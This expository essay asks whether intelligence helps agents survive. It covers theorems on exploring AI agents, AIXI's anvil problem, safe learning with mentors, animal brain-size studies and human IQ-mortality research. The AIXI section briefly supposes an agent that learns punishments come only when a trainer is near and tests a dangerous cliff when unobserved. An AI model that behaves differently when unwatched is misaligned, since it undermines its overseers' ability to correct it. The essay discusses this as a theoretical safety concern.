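Designers would like a guarantee that a learning agent will eventually do well. One such guarantee is *asymptotic optimality*, which means that in every environment whose rules a computer could calculate, the agent's expected future reward eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best that any agent could achieve from the same position. Even an agent that has fallen into a pit meets this standard if it does as well as any agent could at the bottom of the pit. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*,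 prove that the guarantee is dangerous to any agent that has it.

The one assumption their proof needs about the real environment, which they call *No Heaven*, is that no course of action leads to nearly the maximum reward forever. Without it, an agent might find such a course of action and have no reason to explore further.

The main step is to show that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose a laboratory robot has pressed an unmarked red button five times, gained nothing and given up on it for good. Some possible environment is consistent with everything the robot has seen, but in it a sixth press brings the maximum reward forever. In that environment the robot would fall short of the best available result for the rest of its life, so it wouldn't be asymptotically optimal. It therefore has to press the button a sixth time. The same argument applies to every later press, so the robot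 can press the button less and less often but can never stop for good.

The argument covers any plan a computer could carry out, started from any recognisable kind of situation that keeps coming up. If each press has a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the robot, the robot has a 37% chance of surviving a thousand presses and a 0.005% chance of surviving ten thousand. Cohen and colleagues conclude that every event, with probability 1, either happens or becomes inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means that from some point on, the agent has no recognisable opportunity to bring the event about with more than a negligible chance of success.

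One such event is the agent's own destruction. The agent will therefore either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a person or an autopilot with no way of destroying itself would have lost most of its ordinary abilities. The theorem holds however one defines destruction, whether as the end of one individual or the end of all its copies.

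*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent with this guarantee, called Inq. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more, and it would keep trying everything even in a world that contained a paradise.

AIXI doesn't have the guarantee, because it may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified agent that has two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that the date never comes. At the start, trying the uncertain action once is worth 0.59, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it in round 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever give a reward drops below 1%. Another attempt is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent never tries again. It may miss out on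 much more reward, but it also avoids whatever else the action might have done. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and was bothered that he could never safely find out.

The exploration theorem gives another counterexample to the universal version of P1. An agent that explores thoroughly can be more intelligent than a machine that repeats one action forever, because it can succeed in far more environments. But where that one action is harmless and destruction remains possible, the machine will outlast the explorer. The average version of P1 is unaffected, because an agent in a familiar environment has much less need to try unfamiliar actions. The theorem also puts no limit on how long destruction takes, so the explorer might last a million years. AIXI has the highest possible intelligence score without the guarantee, so even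 the greatest intelligence doesn't require endless exploration.

### The anvil problem

Another weakness of AIXI is that it treats itself as separate from its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is running the player's mind. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls agents of this type "dualistic" and contrasts them with embedded agents. Embedded agents, which include every real machine, are smaller than their environment and made of the same sort of parts.

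AIXI considers only worlds that a program could generate, at least approximately. Its own choices are harder to compute than that, so none of the worlds it considers contains AIXI, and it can't represent itself as embedded in its world. It could have an accurate model of the metal box that houses it and still be unable to represent that its thinking takes place inside the box. Critics therefore worry that it might drop an anvil on the box to see what happens.

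This is consistent with the results about death. AIXI can consider the possibility that its observations will stop, but it has no good reason to connect this possibility with the anvil. The essay *The Problem with AIXI* points out that people learn about death by watching others die and concluding that they themselves are the same kind of thing. AIXI can't draw this conclusion, because it doesn't count itself among the things it observes. Its own observations have never stopped, so in the simplest programs that fit its past, they continue.

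Trainers could punish AIXI whenever it went near anything dangerous. The essay accepts that AIXI would generalise very well from such lessons, but argues that the lessons could still fail. AIXI might suspect that a large reward lies at the bottom of a cliff and consider a small punishment worth the chance of getting it. It might also notice that punishments come only when a trainer's hand is near the button, and test the cliff when nobody is there.

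Hutter reportedly thinks the problem won't matter in practice. According to a reader who had discussed it with him, AIXI would see its own hand through its camera and build a model of its body, leaving out only the part that produces its choices. Another reader objected that humans aren't naturally immune either, since small children would kill themselves in this way if their parents didn't watch them. These replies make it plausible that a well-taught AIXI would avoid anvils, but it would still lack the idea that its thinking could be damaged.

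Other researchers have changed the model itself. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied AIXI-like agents whose environment contains their code and can read and rewrite it. Wyeth and Hutter favour reflective AIXI, which also considers worlds containing agents like itself. It still needs unlimited computing power, and they find it unclear how it would treat self-improvement.

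### Learning without fatal mistakes

Intelligence alone can't make exploration safe. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues illustrate this in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) with a choice they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. No learner can guarantee a good result without some further assumption.

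Most theories of learning assume that the agent can recover from every mistake. That is reasonable for a game or a simulator, but a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. Designers can reduce this risk by giving the agent prior knowledge, such as a list of catastrophic actions or a way of behaving that they already know to be safe. They can also make it explore cautiously, for example by allowing only actions that it can probably undo. A cautious agent has a better chance of surviving but gives up asymptotic optimality, because it may never discover the best course of action.

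Another solution is to give the agent a mentor. Hutter remarks that a robot controlled by AIXI would start with almost no knowledge of the world and, without a teacher, would run out of battery. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. It lets a mentor choose the next action when it expects to learn enough from doing so. They prove that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, while the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero.

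They also tested an approximation of Mentee in a simulated grid of 100 squares, where each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap that would take away 30 points per step forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee earned more points than the mentor while deferring to it on about 7% of steps. It also beat Inq and two other asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee's survival still isn't guaranteed, because only its exploration is safe, and it could walk into a trap while taking an action it wrongly predicts to be best.

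How much help an agent needs depends on how well it can apply what it has learned to new situations. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) assume that an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. They show that even then, in some cases, an agent must either keep asking for help at a steady rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that the agent could learn in a world without catastrophes, the agent can ask less and less often while its risk approaches the mentor's. The 2025 paper extends this result to agents that must also earn reward.

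All these theorems describe idealised agents, and Martin and colleagues warn that the computable agents people build may behave differently. Cohen and colleagues in effect reply that their result's generality makes it more relevant to advanced AI, since it applies to any asymptotically optimal agent that can't rule out any computable environment in advance. But no existing system has to perform well in every computable environment. Designers choose what a system can do, train it on what people already know and can let it make its worst mistakes in simulation. For example, the approximation of AIXI that learned Pac-Man could play again after the ghosts caught it.

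## Brain size, learning and survival in animals

Studies of animals can test P1 in a way that theorems can't, because an animal's intelligence uses energy, takes time to grow and has to work among predators and rivals. Many biologists who study the question start from the *cognitive buffer hypothesis* that a large brain protects an animal by letting it respond to new dangers with new behaviour. Stanford University's *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk, Stanford research shows* gives the example of a habitat that turns cold. An animal that can't grow thicker fur might still build a warmer nest or spend more time in the sun.

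If the hypothesis is right, species with large brains should also have evolved longer lives. Clever animals would die less often from accidents and attacks, so more of them would live long enough to benefit from bodies that age slowly. Natural selection would then favour slower ageing.

### Brain size as a proxy for intelligence

Nobody has measured how well hundreds of species reach their goals across many environments, so most studies measure brains instead. Absolute brain size is hard to interpret because big animals have big brains. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, mammal brains range from less than 0.1 grams in the Etruscan pygmy shrew to more than 9 kilograms in the sperm whale.

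Researchers use *relative brain size*, which compares an animal's brain with what is typical for its body weight. They plot brain mass against body mass for many species on logarithmic scales, fit a line, and measure how far each species lies above or below it. For example, a Barbary macaque and a siamang (a kind of gibbon) both weigh about 11 kg, so the line predicts about the same brain mass for both. The British Ecological Society's *Survival of the thickest* puts the macaque's brain at 95 grams and the siamang's at 123, so the siamang has the larger relative brain size.

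Relative brain size is also a flawed measure of intelligence, because it rises when a species evolves a smaller body but keeps the same size brain, even though the species may be no cleverer. Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, cite a comparison of mammals and birds in which absolute brain size predicted success in tests of self-control, but relative brain size was not strongly linked to it.

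Related species also aren't independent evidence. If ten parrot species inherited both large brains and long lives from one ancestor, they are closer to one example than to ten. Most of the comparisons between species described here use evolutionary family trees to correct for this.

### Length of life in birds

Minias and Podlaszczuk (2017), in *Longevity is associated with relative brain size in birds*, compared the longest recorded lifespans of 384 bird species from 23 orders. They adjusted for how much each species had been studied, because biologists are more likely to find a very old bird in a well-studied species, and for captivity, which can lengthen life. They also adjusted for body mass, latitude, clutch size, incubation time and how developed chicks are at hatching. After these adjustments, species with larger relative brain sizes lived longer, although the correlation was fairly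 weak. Brain sizes seem to have diversified before lifespans did, which fits the idea that large brains led to long lives.

The *expensive brain hypothesis* offers another explanation. Large brains take a long time to grow, so species that have them develop slowly, put more effort into each offspring and live longer. This could happen even if intelligence didn't help them survive. Smeele, Conde and colleagues (2022) tested both explanations in *Coevolution of relative brain size and life expectancy in parrots*, using zoo records of 133,818 birds. They could estimate life expectancy for 217 species, from under two years for one small fig parrot to over 35 years for the scarlet macaw. Accounting for development time and clutch size reduced the effect of brain size only from 0.22 to 0.18 on a standardised scale. The effect should have disappeared if slow development were the whole explanation,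 so brain size appears to have a small direct effect on life expectancy.

Zoo parrots face no predators and seldom go hungry, so their extra years must come mostly from slower ageing. The cognitive buffer hypothesis predicts slower ageing in a lineage whose wild ancestors were good at avoiding danger. But this doesn't show that more intelligent parrots outlive others of the same species.

Animals that people have moved to new places provide a more direct test of whether larger brains help in unfamiliar conditions. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* (Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues, 2015) cites studies in which larger-brained species of mammals, birds and reptiles, but not fishes, were more likely to establish themselves after such a move.

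### Traffic and predators

Cars are a new danger for birds, and some birds learn to deal with them. Crows in the lane of an approaching car, for example, often walk to the other lane. Møller and Erritzøe (2017), in *Brain size in birds is related to traffic accidents*, examined 3,521 dead birds of 251 species that people had brought to a taxidermist, mostly from one part of Denmark. The proportion killed by traffic fell from 60% among birds with the smallest brains relative to their body size to zero among those with the largest. The size of the liver, heart and lungs made no such difference, so the result probably isn't explained by traffic victims having small organs in general.

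Every bird in the sample was dead, however, so the study shows that birds with larger brains died less often from traffic, not that they lived longer. Some larger-brained birds may have lived away from roads and died of other causes. Møller and Erritzøe also estimate that traffic kills only about 0.1% of the world's birds each year, so avoiding it would add little to the average bird's life.

*Predation risk in relation to brain size in alternative prey* (Møller, Hongisto and Korpimäki, 2020) compares the head sizes of 153 birds killed by pygmy owls in Finland, which store dead prey in nest boxes for the winter, with those of 333 live birds caught in nets. The owls' victims had smaller heads than the live birds in 2018, when owls were common, but not clearly so in 2017, when there were fewer owls. The paper also cites a sharper contrast among female eider ducks, where those with larger heads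 survived better in years of high predation but worse in years of lower mortality. A large brain may therefore be an advantage only when the danger is high enough. The live birds in the Finnish study were also in better condition than the victims, so good feeding may explain part of the difference in head size.

Kotrschal and colleagues avoided many of these problems by changing brain size themselves. They bred guppies for large or small brains over several generations, until the two types differed by up to 14% in brain size but not in body size. The large-brained fish did better in tests of learning. The researchers then put 800 guppies into each of six artificial streams, with equal numbers of each sex and brain type, and added a pike cichlid, a natural predator of guppies, to each stream in week seven. By week 20 the estimated survival rates were as follows:

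| | Large-brained | Small-brained |
|---|---|---|
| Females | 50.2% | 43.6% |
| Males | 38.3% | 40.0% |

Large-brained females survived 13.5% longer on average than small-brained ones. The difference between large-brained and small-brained males was small and could easily be due to chance. Kotrschal and colleagues suggest that large-brained males lost their advantage because they were also more colourful, which attracts females but makes fish easier for predators to see. They had expected something like this before the experiment, which makes the explanation more credible, but they didn't test it separately.

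This is strong evidence that a larger brain can help an animal survive. But the researchers fed the fish almost as much as they could eat, so the energy needs of a larger brain were less of a disadvantage than they would be in a stream with little food.

### Young primates and their parents

A large brain may also help an animal keep its young alive. *Slowly but Surely* (Song and van Schaik, 2025) used long-term studies of 18 wild primate species to measure how many females survived to breeding age. A larger share survived in larger-brained species, even though their young take longer to reach that age and so have more time in which to die. An increase of one standard deviation in relative brain size was associated with a rise of 0.77 standard deviations in survival, compared with 0.47 for the same increase in body size.

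The benefit was already visible by the age of one, when a young primate can do little for itself. Song and van Schaik therefore attribute it mainly to parents, who feed their young and watch for and drive off predators. This care gives the young time to learn skills, since they don't have to find all their own food. If this is right, the infant survives largely because of its parents' intelligence.

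They also consider that brain size may not be the cause. A mother's death puts her dependent young at great risk, so natural selection may favour females that breed slowly and take good care of themselves. That alone would improve the survival of both mothers and young. With only 18 species, it is difficult to separate the effect of large brains from that of slow breeding and self-care.

### What large brains cost

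Brain tissue uses nearly ten times as much energy as many other tissues of the same weight, and Minias and Podlaszczuk note that an animal can't temporarily reduce the brain's energy supply. An adult human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses nearly 20% of its energy. An animal with a larger brain must eat more or use less energy for something else, such as growth or reproduction.

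Song and van Schaik report that among primates, an increase of one standard deviation in relative brain size goes with a delay of 0.6 standard deviations in first breeding, a fall of 0.5 in the yearly birth rate, and a rise of only 0.2 in maximum lifespan. Populations of the primates with the largest brains would hardly grow even if no animals died. Large-brained species also tend to live at lower densities. For example, Barbary macaques average 36 animals per square kilometre, while siamangs, which have the same weight and diet, average 14.

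Guppies showed a similar trade-off between brain size and reproduction. *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals* (Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues, 2016) cites an earlier experiment in which large-brained guppies had 19% fewer offspring than small-brained ones. In the streams, about 15% more of the large-brained females were alive at the end. Multiplying the two (1.15 × 0.81) gives about 7% fewer offspring for the large-brained type. This comparison is rough, because the numbers come from different experiments and a female that lives longer can breed more often. But it shows how a larger brain can help an individual survive without helping it leave more descendants.

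### Breeding insects for learning

Some researchers have bred animals for learning ability, which is closer to intelligence than brain size is. *Learning ability and longevity* (Burger, Kolss and colleagues, 2008) explains why this should reveal hidden drawbacks. Selective breeding can greatly improve learning in animals from fruit flies to rats, so these species already had the genetic potential to learn better. If better learning were useful and had no drawbacks, natural selection should already have produced it.

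Fruit flies that learn better do seem to survive less well. Mery and Kawecki found that flies bred for better learning competed less well for scarce food as larvae, as Nepoux, Babin and colleagues (2015) recount in *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster*. Burger and colleagues found that flies bred this way lived 15% shorter lives on average than flies from unselected populations. They also tested flies that had become long-lived through other selection, and these learned almost 40% worse than normal when young, though not when old. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* reports that flies that evolved on poor food became better at surviving on it and worse at learning.

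Not every experiment has shown this trade-off. Nepoux and colleagues crossed 12 inbred lines of fruit flies in all 144 combinations. Genes that improved learning didn't consistently reduce the flies' ability to cope with poor food or infection. However, with so few lines, the experiment could have detected only a strong connection, and the researchers didn't measure how long the flies lived.

Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues (2019), in *What are the costs of learning?*, studied parasitic wasps that their group had bred over ten generations to learn quickly to connect a colour with food. The fast learners had brains of normal size, which is another reason not to equate brain size with intelligence. They also had normal fat reserves, body size and numbers of eggs. In tests of long-term memory, they remembered the colour better than unselected wasps four and five days after a single lesson.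 When the researchers stopped selecting for learning, the ability declined slowly, which suggests that it was a slight disadvantage.

The wasps' lifespans are weaker evidence than the overall result that fast learning is harmless. The fast learners died at an estimated 1.22 times the rate of the others, with a margin of error from 0.88 to 1.69. That range includes no difference, but it also includes a disadvantage as large as the one in fruit flies. The wasps also lived comfortably, with plenty of honey and water. Liefting and colleagues think the larger disadvantages may be the time an animal spends learning and the mistakes it makes when it quickly learns something unreliable.

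*The quick are the dead*, a field study of pheasants, may be an example of this. It found that birds that were slower to reverse a learned association survived longer in the wild. Dropping an old rule quickly helps when the world has changed, but a bird that drops a good rule after one misleading experience could put itself in danger. The study is correlational, so some other trait associated with slow reversal may have kept the birds alive.

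### Why large brains can both prevent and promote extinction

A species can die out even if its members are good at staying alive, because a population lasts only as long as births keep up with deaths. Studies of past and present extinctions seem to conflict on whether large brains help a species survive.

*Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compares 291 living mammal species with 50 that disappeared between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, a period of rapid climate change and spreading human hunters. Brains don't fossilise, so the study uses the space inside the skull as a measure of brain size. After adjustment for body size and differences between orders, the living species had brains 53% larger than the extinct ones. Body size was the best predictor of which species died out, but adding brain size improved the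 prediction.

The difference shrinks to 14% after a full correction for ancestry. Much of the larger figure comes from whole groups with small brains, such as the giant sloths and giant marsupials. Many of these lived in South America or Australia, where animals had no experience of human hunters, so they may have died out partly because of where they lived.

The biologist Eric Abelson found a similar advantage over a much longer timespan. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores*, he studied 224 carnivore species that lived between 40 million and 12,000 years ago, and those with larger brains for their body size were much less likely to die out in a given period. Among the largest tenth of species, however, even doubling brain size made little difference.

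Among living mammals, the pattern is reversed. In an earlier study, *Brain size is correlated with endangerment status in mammals* (2016), Abelson found that species with larger brains relative to their bodies are at greater risk, especially if they have small bodies. To find out why, Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues tested which of several possible causal chains best fitted data on 474 mammal species. In the full sample, brain size had no direct effect on a species' official risk category. But larger brains were associated with longer pregnancies and later weaning, which were associated with greater risk. Among primates, large brains also had a direct link with risk that slow breeding didn't explain.

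Slow breeding matters because it exposes an animal to hunters for longer before it can reproduce. Suppose hunters kill 5% of a population every year, on top of all other deaths. A young animal that can breed after one year has a 95% chance of escaping them until then. One that needs ten years has only a 60% chance (0.95^10). To do as well as the fast breeder, the slow breeder would have to cut its yearly risk from hunters to about 0.5%. A large brain that halved the yearly risk but delayed breeding this long could therefore still leave the species worse off.

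A large brain can therefore lower each animal's risk of death while making the population slower to replace the animals it loses. Which effect matters more depends on the threat. Abelson notes that extinctions were rare for most of the 40 million years in the fossil study, whereas human pressure may now overwhelm any benefit of intelligence. For example, intelligence can't protect an aquatic mammal from polluted water. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues' results for hunted species fit this account, since longer pregnancies and later weaning went with greater extinction risk among them too. They found no clear pattern in the species threatened by habitat loss but not hunting, though that sample had only 40 species.

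Different threats can't fully explain the different results, because people were also hunting during the Late Quaternary. The studies also cover different animals. Dembitzer and colleagues left out all mammals under 1.4 kg, while the effect Abelson found in modern mammals is strongest in small ones. The earlier extinctions had also removed many large mammals with small brains, so those species can't appear among today's endangered animals. And the official categories are estimates of a species' extinction risk, which may be wrong.

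Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues cite a study that found large-brained birds at no greater risk of extinction than other birds. They suggest this is because many bird mothers have help feeding their chicks, so a large brain doesn't reduce the number of young they can raise.

### Clever animals with short lives

Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, which are all *cephalopods*, are the hardest case for the cognitive buffer hypothesis. They have some of the largest brains for their size of any invertebrates, and Basava and colleagues compare the complexity of their behaviour to that of birds and mammals. Yet many live short, mostly solitary lives and die after breeding once, so they can't protect or teach their young as primates do.

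Basava and colleagues compared 79 cephalopod species and found larger brains in those living in shallow water and on the sea floor, where food is plentiful and the surroundings are complex. They found no link between brain size and measures of social life. The results match a mathematical model in which a brain is worth having if it helps an animal learn enough to find the extra food the brain needs. In that model, knowledge can be useful because it increases the number of offspring or reduces the chance of dying before breeding, and neither benefit requires a long life.

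An octopus that is good at finding crabs and hiding from seals may be more likely to survive until it breeds, but its intelligence doesn't prevent its death soon afterwards. Octopuses are therefore an exception to the supposed connection between large brains and long lives. Intelligence may still help them survive, because a less intelligent octopus in the same place might die even earlier. Testing this would require comparing octopuses of the same species, as Kotrschal and colleagues did with guppies.

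Cephalopods are an exception, and so are some mammals. Basava and colleagues cite an analysis of whales and dolphins in which the species with larger brains had shorter lives. Song and van Schaik report the same for carnivores whose young receive a lot of care from animals other than the mother.

### What the animal evidence means for P1

The weak version of P1, that some intelligence helps some agents survive, is well supported. The best evidence is the experiment on female guppies, because the researchers controlled which fish had larger brains. The universal version, that greater intelligence always helps an agent survive, is false for animals, since flies bred to learn better died sooner.

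Moderate evidence supports the claim that more intelligence helps individuals survive, on average, in familiar environments. Across many birds and primates, larger brains are associated with better survival. But most of this evidence compares species rather than individuals and uses brain size as a proxy for intelligence. For lineages, there is no stable average effect, because large brains seem to have protected many mammals in the past but are now associated with a greater risk of extinction.

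The favourable results also call for caution because large brains evolved in lineages where their benefits outweighed their drawbacks, and natural selection will have tended to remove them elsewhere. Parrots may live long partly because of their brains, but a larger brain might only make a sparrow need more food, without lengthening its life. The comparisons show where intelligence has helped, but they can't show that more of it would help an animal chosen at random.

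The slow breeding that endangers large-brained mammals has no obvious equivalent in AI systems, because a program can copy itself without pregnancy or raising young. But AI systems still need energy to compute and time to learn, and a system that learns quickly can learn the wrong thing.

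## Human intelligence, length of life and the survival of the species

Researchers who study people can compare individuals within one species and use test scores, which measure reasoning more directly than brain size does. Scotland has unusually good records for this because its schools tested nearly every eleven-year-old in 1932 and again in 1947.

### Test scores and length of life

In June 1947, teachers gave 70,805 children born in 1936 a 45-minute test made up mostly of reasoning questions. *Childhood IQ and survival to 79* (Čukić, Brett and colleagues, 2017) matched the scores of 66,616 of them to death records up to 2015, by which time more than 25,000 had died. Each extra standard deviation in childhood score was associated with a 20% lower risk of death at any given time (hazard ratio 0.80).

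A *standard deviation* measures how widely scores are spread, and on the usual IQ scale it is 15 points. A *hazard ratio* compares the death rates of two groups among people still alive at the same age. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 people with average scores die in a year. A hazard ratio of 0.80 per standard deviation means that about 8 in every 1,000 people who scored 15 points higher die that year. For a difference of 30 points, the ratio is 0.80 × 0.80, or 0.64.

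This doesn't mean higher scorers live 20% longer. To reach 79, a person has to survive every year before it, so if the death rate at every age is multiplied by some factor, the chance of reaching 79 is raised to the power of that factor. About 45% of the lowest-scoring fifth reached 79. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the top fifth is about 2.8 standard deviations above the average person in the bottom fifth, which gives a hazard ratio of 0.80<sup>2.8</sup>, or 0.54. The predicted survival of the top fifth is then 0.45<sup>0.54</sup>, or 65%, roughly what Čukić and colleagues observed.

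The death rate fell steadily from the lowest scores to the highest, so the overall result doesn't come only from a small group of children with serious disabilities. Men in the top tenth died at half the rate of men in the bottom tenth, and for women the ratio was 0.41.

Studies elsewhere have found similar results. *Adverse Childhood Experiences, Neurocognitive Functions, and Long-Term Mortality Risk* (Yu, Haynie and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis that combined 16 long-term studies. People whose IQ was one standard deviation higher had 21% lower mortality if they were tested as children, and 25% lower if they were tested as young adults. The psychologist Ian Deary, who helped to start this line of research, compares the strength of the link to that of obesity, high blood pressure or smoking in early adulthood.

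Calvin, Batty and colleagues (2017), in *Childhood intelligence in relation to major causes of death*, broke down the deaths among the Scots born in 1936:

| Cause of death | Hazard ratio per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Respiratory disease | 0.72 |
| Coronary heart disease | 0.75 |
| Stroke | 0.76 |
| Injury | 0.81 |
| Cancers related to smoking | 0.82 |
| Digestive disease | 0.82 |
| Dementia | 0.84 |
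| Suicide | 0.87 (could be chance) |
| Cancers not related to smoking | 0.96 (could be chance) |

The difference between the two groups of cancers suggests that smoking explains part of the link. But people with higher scores were also less likely to die of injuries or dementia, so smoking probably doesn't explain all of it.

### Does intelligence itself lengthen life?

Children from richer families tend to score higher and live longer, so family background could produce the link even if intelligence had no effect. It seems to explain only a little of it. When Calvin and colleagues adjusted for three measures of childhood circumstances and for signs of physical health, the estimated effects on the main causes of death shrank by 10–26%. Iveson, Altschul and Deary (2020), in *Do childhood socioeconomic circumstances moderate the association*, compared 5,318 people from the same survey by their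 fathers' occupations. A higher childhood score and a father with a more skilled job each independently predicted a longer life. Higher scores were clearly linked to longer life even among the children of unskilled workers, where the hazard ratio was 0.78.

A father's job, however, is a crude measure of childhood circumstances. Siblings share much more, including their parents' income, their home and usually their diet. *Intelligence and all-cause mortality in the 6-Day Sample* (Iveson, Čukić and colleagues, 2017) compared siblings from 728 Scottish families. The hazard ratio was 0.76 before accounting for family and 0.79 when people were compared only with their own siblings, so most of the link remains within families. But siblings differ in about half of the genes that vary between people, and an illness may have harmed both one sibling's test score and their later health.

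Čukić and colleagues cite research on three groups of twins which estimated that genetic differences account for as much as 85–95% of the link between intelligence and length of life. This estimate is consistent with two explanations. The same genes might produce both a quicker brain and a healthier body, in which case intelligence would be a sign of good health and not a cause of it. Or genes might make some people more intelligent, and those people might live longer because they make better decisions.

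*Longitudinal cohort study of childhood IQ and survival up to age 76* (Whalley and Deary, 2001) calls the first possibility "system integrity". Some evidence supports it. Čukić and colleagues report that simple reaction time, which involves very little reasoning, statistically accounts for much of the link between intelligence and survival. Whalley and Deary also suggest that a low IQ score at age eleven may partly reflect earlier harm, such as poor nutrition or childhood illness, that could itself shorten life.

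Schooling and work are harder to separate from intelligence. *Cognitive function in adolescence and the risk for premature diabetes* covers nearly 2.3 million Israelis who took a cognitive test at 16 to 19, before military service. The lowest-scoring fifth died at 1.84 times the rate of the highest-scoring fifth, but the gap narrowed after adjustment for education, neighbourhood and several other factors. In a smaller Scottish group, Calvin and colleagues found that adjusting for smoking and adult social position together weakened the links between intelligence and different causes of death by 16–58%.

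Subtracting these amounts could remove part of the effect of intelligence, because a clever child may live longer by staying at school, getting a safer job and not smoking. On the other hand, schooling can raise test scores, especially those from the late teens, so some of the apparent benefit of intelligence may be a benefit of education.

Smoking offers better evidence that intelligence has an effect of its own. Deary's lecture *Intelligence, health and death* (2005) describes a group of Scots born in 1921, who mostly took up smoking before anyone had warned them that it was dangerous. Their childhood intelligence scores were unrelated to whether they started, but once the warnings became widely known, those with higher scores were more likely to quit. This is what one would expect if intelligence helps people act on information. Managing one's health involves many other tasks that depend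 on this ability, such as recognising early symptoms and taking medicines correctly.

The benefit of intelligence may also depend on having the means to use it. Yu and colleagues followed 49,853 American children into their fifties. After adjustment for family background and health at birth, each additional standard deviation of IQ at age seven was associated with a hazard ratio for death of 0.85. The ratio was 0.77 among children with little adversity, but 0.96, statistically indistinguishable from no effect, among the 8,731 whose early years combined parental separation with poverty. The Scottish comparison by fathers' jobs found no such pattern, so the two countries may differ, or a father's job may not reflect the kinds of hardship that matter.

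Intelligence therefore probably causes some of the difference in length of life, through decisions about health and access to safer surroundings. Nobody has established how much, because no experiment has raised the intelligence of a randomly chosen group of children and followed them to old age.

### Abler soldiers in the Second World War

People with higher intelligence scores usually live longer, but this pattern reversed among men in one Aberdeen cohort during the Second World War. Whalley and Deary traced about 80% of the 2,792 Aberdeen children born in 1921 who had taken an intelligence test in 1932. Those who scored 15 points lower were only 79% as likely to be alive at 76. The link was weaker in men than in women, and the timing of the deaths suggested that the war was the reason. Survival among high-scoring men dropped suddenly during the war and didn't overtake survival among low-scoring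 men until later in life. Starr, Deary and Whalley (2008) report in *All-cause mortality in the Aberdeen 1921 birth cohort* that men in the top quarter of scores were significantly more likely to die during the war.

*Childhood IQ and in-service mortality in Scottish Army personnel* (Corley, Crang and Deary, 2009) repeated the Aberdeen test for the whole of Scotland, using Army records. Among soldiers with known childhood scores, the 470 who died had an average IQ of 100.8, compared with 97.4 for those who survived. The difference is less than a quarter of a standard deviation, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

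Whalley and Deary had suggested that the armed forces turned away some men with low scores, which would have kept them out of danger. That could help explain the Aberdeen result, but it explains the national result less well because everyone in that comparison was already in the Army. Deary later wondered whether more technical warfare had required more skilled men at the front.

Rank may also have played a part. According to *Study Ties High IQ to High KIA Rate* (2008), a news report on the Army research, about 60% of the dead were low-ranking soldiers, whose average score was 95.3. The non-commissioned officers who died averaged 106.7 and the officers 121.9, which raised the average for the dead above that of the survivors. Perhaps the Army promoted more able men into more dangerous jobs, but testing this would require comparing the dead with survivors of the same rank.

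On either of the last two explanations, the men died because other people noticed their ability and gave them dangerous work, not because they reasoned badly. This is another way in which being known to be intelligent can be a disadvantage, like the investor's distrust of a well-informed partner. It also separates the two halves of P1 again, since a skilled officer may have done more to win the war, as he wanted, but been less likely to survive it.

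### Mayr and Sagan on whether intelligence helps a species last

Studies of individuals can't show whether intelligence helps a species survive, and only one species has ever been intelligent enough to build a technological civilisation. Mayr and Sagan drew opposite conclusions from that single case.

Mayr noted that eyes have evolved independently scores of times, but high intelligence only once, among what he estimated might be 50 billion species. He suggested two possible reasons. Natural selection may not favour high intelligence, and millions of species do well without it. Or high intelligence may be extremely difficult to acquire, because brains need so much energy and large ones evolve only in a rare combination of circumstances. For example, Mayr cited a suggestion that human ancestors first had to stop living in trees, so that mothers had their arms free to carry helpless babies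 while the babies' brains finished growing.

These two reasons have different consequences for P1. If high intelligence is rare because natural selection doesn't favour it, then it probably doesn't help its owners to survive and reproduce. If it is rare only because it is difficult to acquire, it could be very useful to any species that acquires it. The rarity of intelligence is therefore weaker evidence against Sagan's principle than Mayr's reply suggests.

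Sagan counted planets instead of species, and the only planet known to have life has produced a species with radio telescopes. Evolution there has another 5 billion years to run. He also pointed out that our ancestors include bacteria and other single-celled organisms, so some of those organisms' descendants did become intelligent. The first species or civilisation to develop intelligence or advanced technology may also stop others from doing so. Sagan suggested that the Aztecs might eventually have built radio telescopes if Europeans had not destroyed their civilisation.

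Sagan accused Mayr of inconsistency. If we can generalise from Earth, then inhabited planets should normally produce intelligence. If we can't, Mayr's count of species proves nothing about life elsewhere. The second objection is stronger. Mayr's 50 billion species all lived on one planet and share ancestors, so they are not independent trials.

But Sagan's single example, Earth, is even weaker evidence. Anyone who asks how often intelligence arises will find that it arose on their own planet, whether it does so on one inhabited planet in ten or one in a trillion. Sagan conceded that neither side's arguments were compelling and wanted to settle the matter by listening for radio signals, but Mayr thought the search had practically no chance of success.

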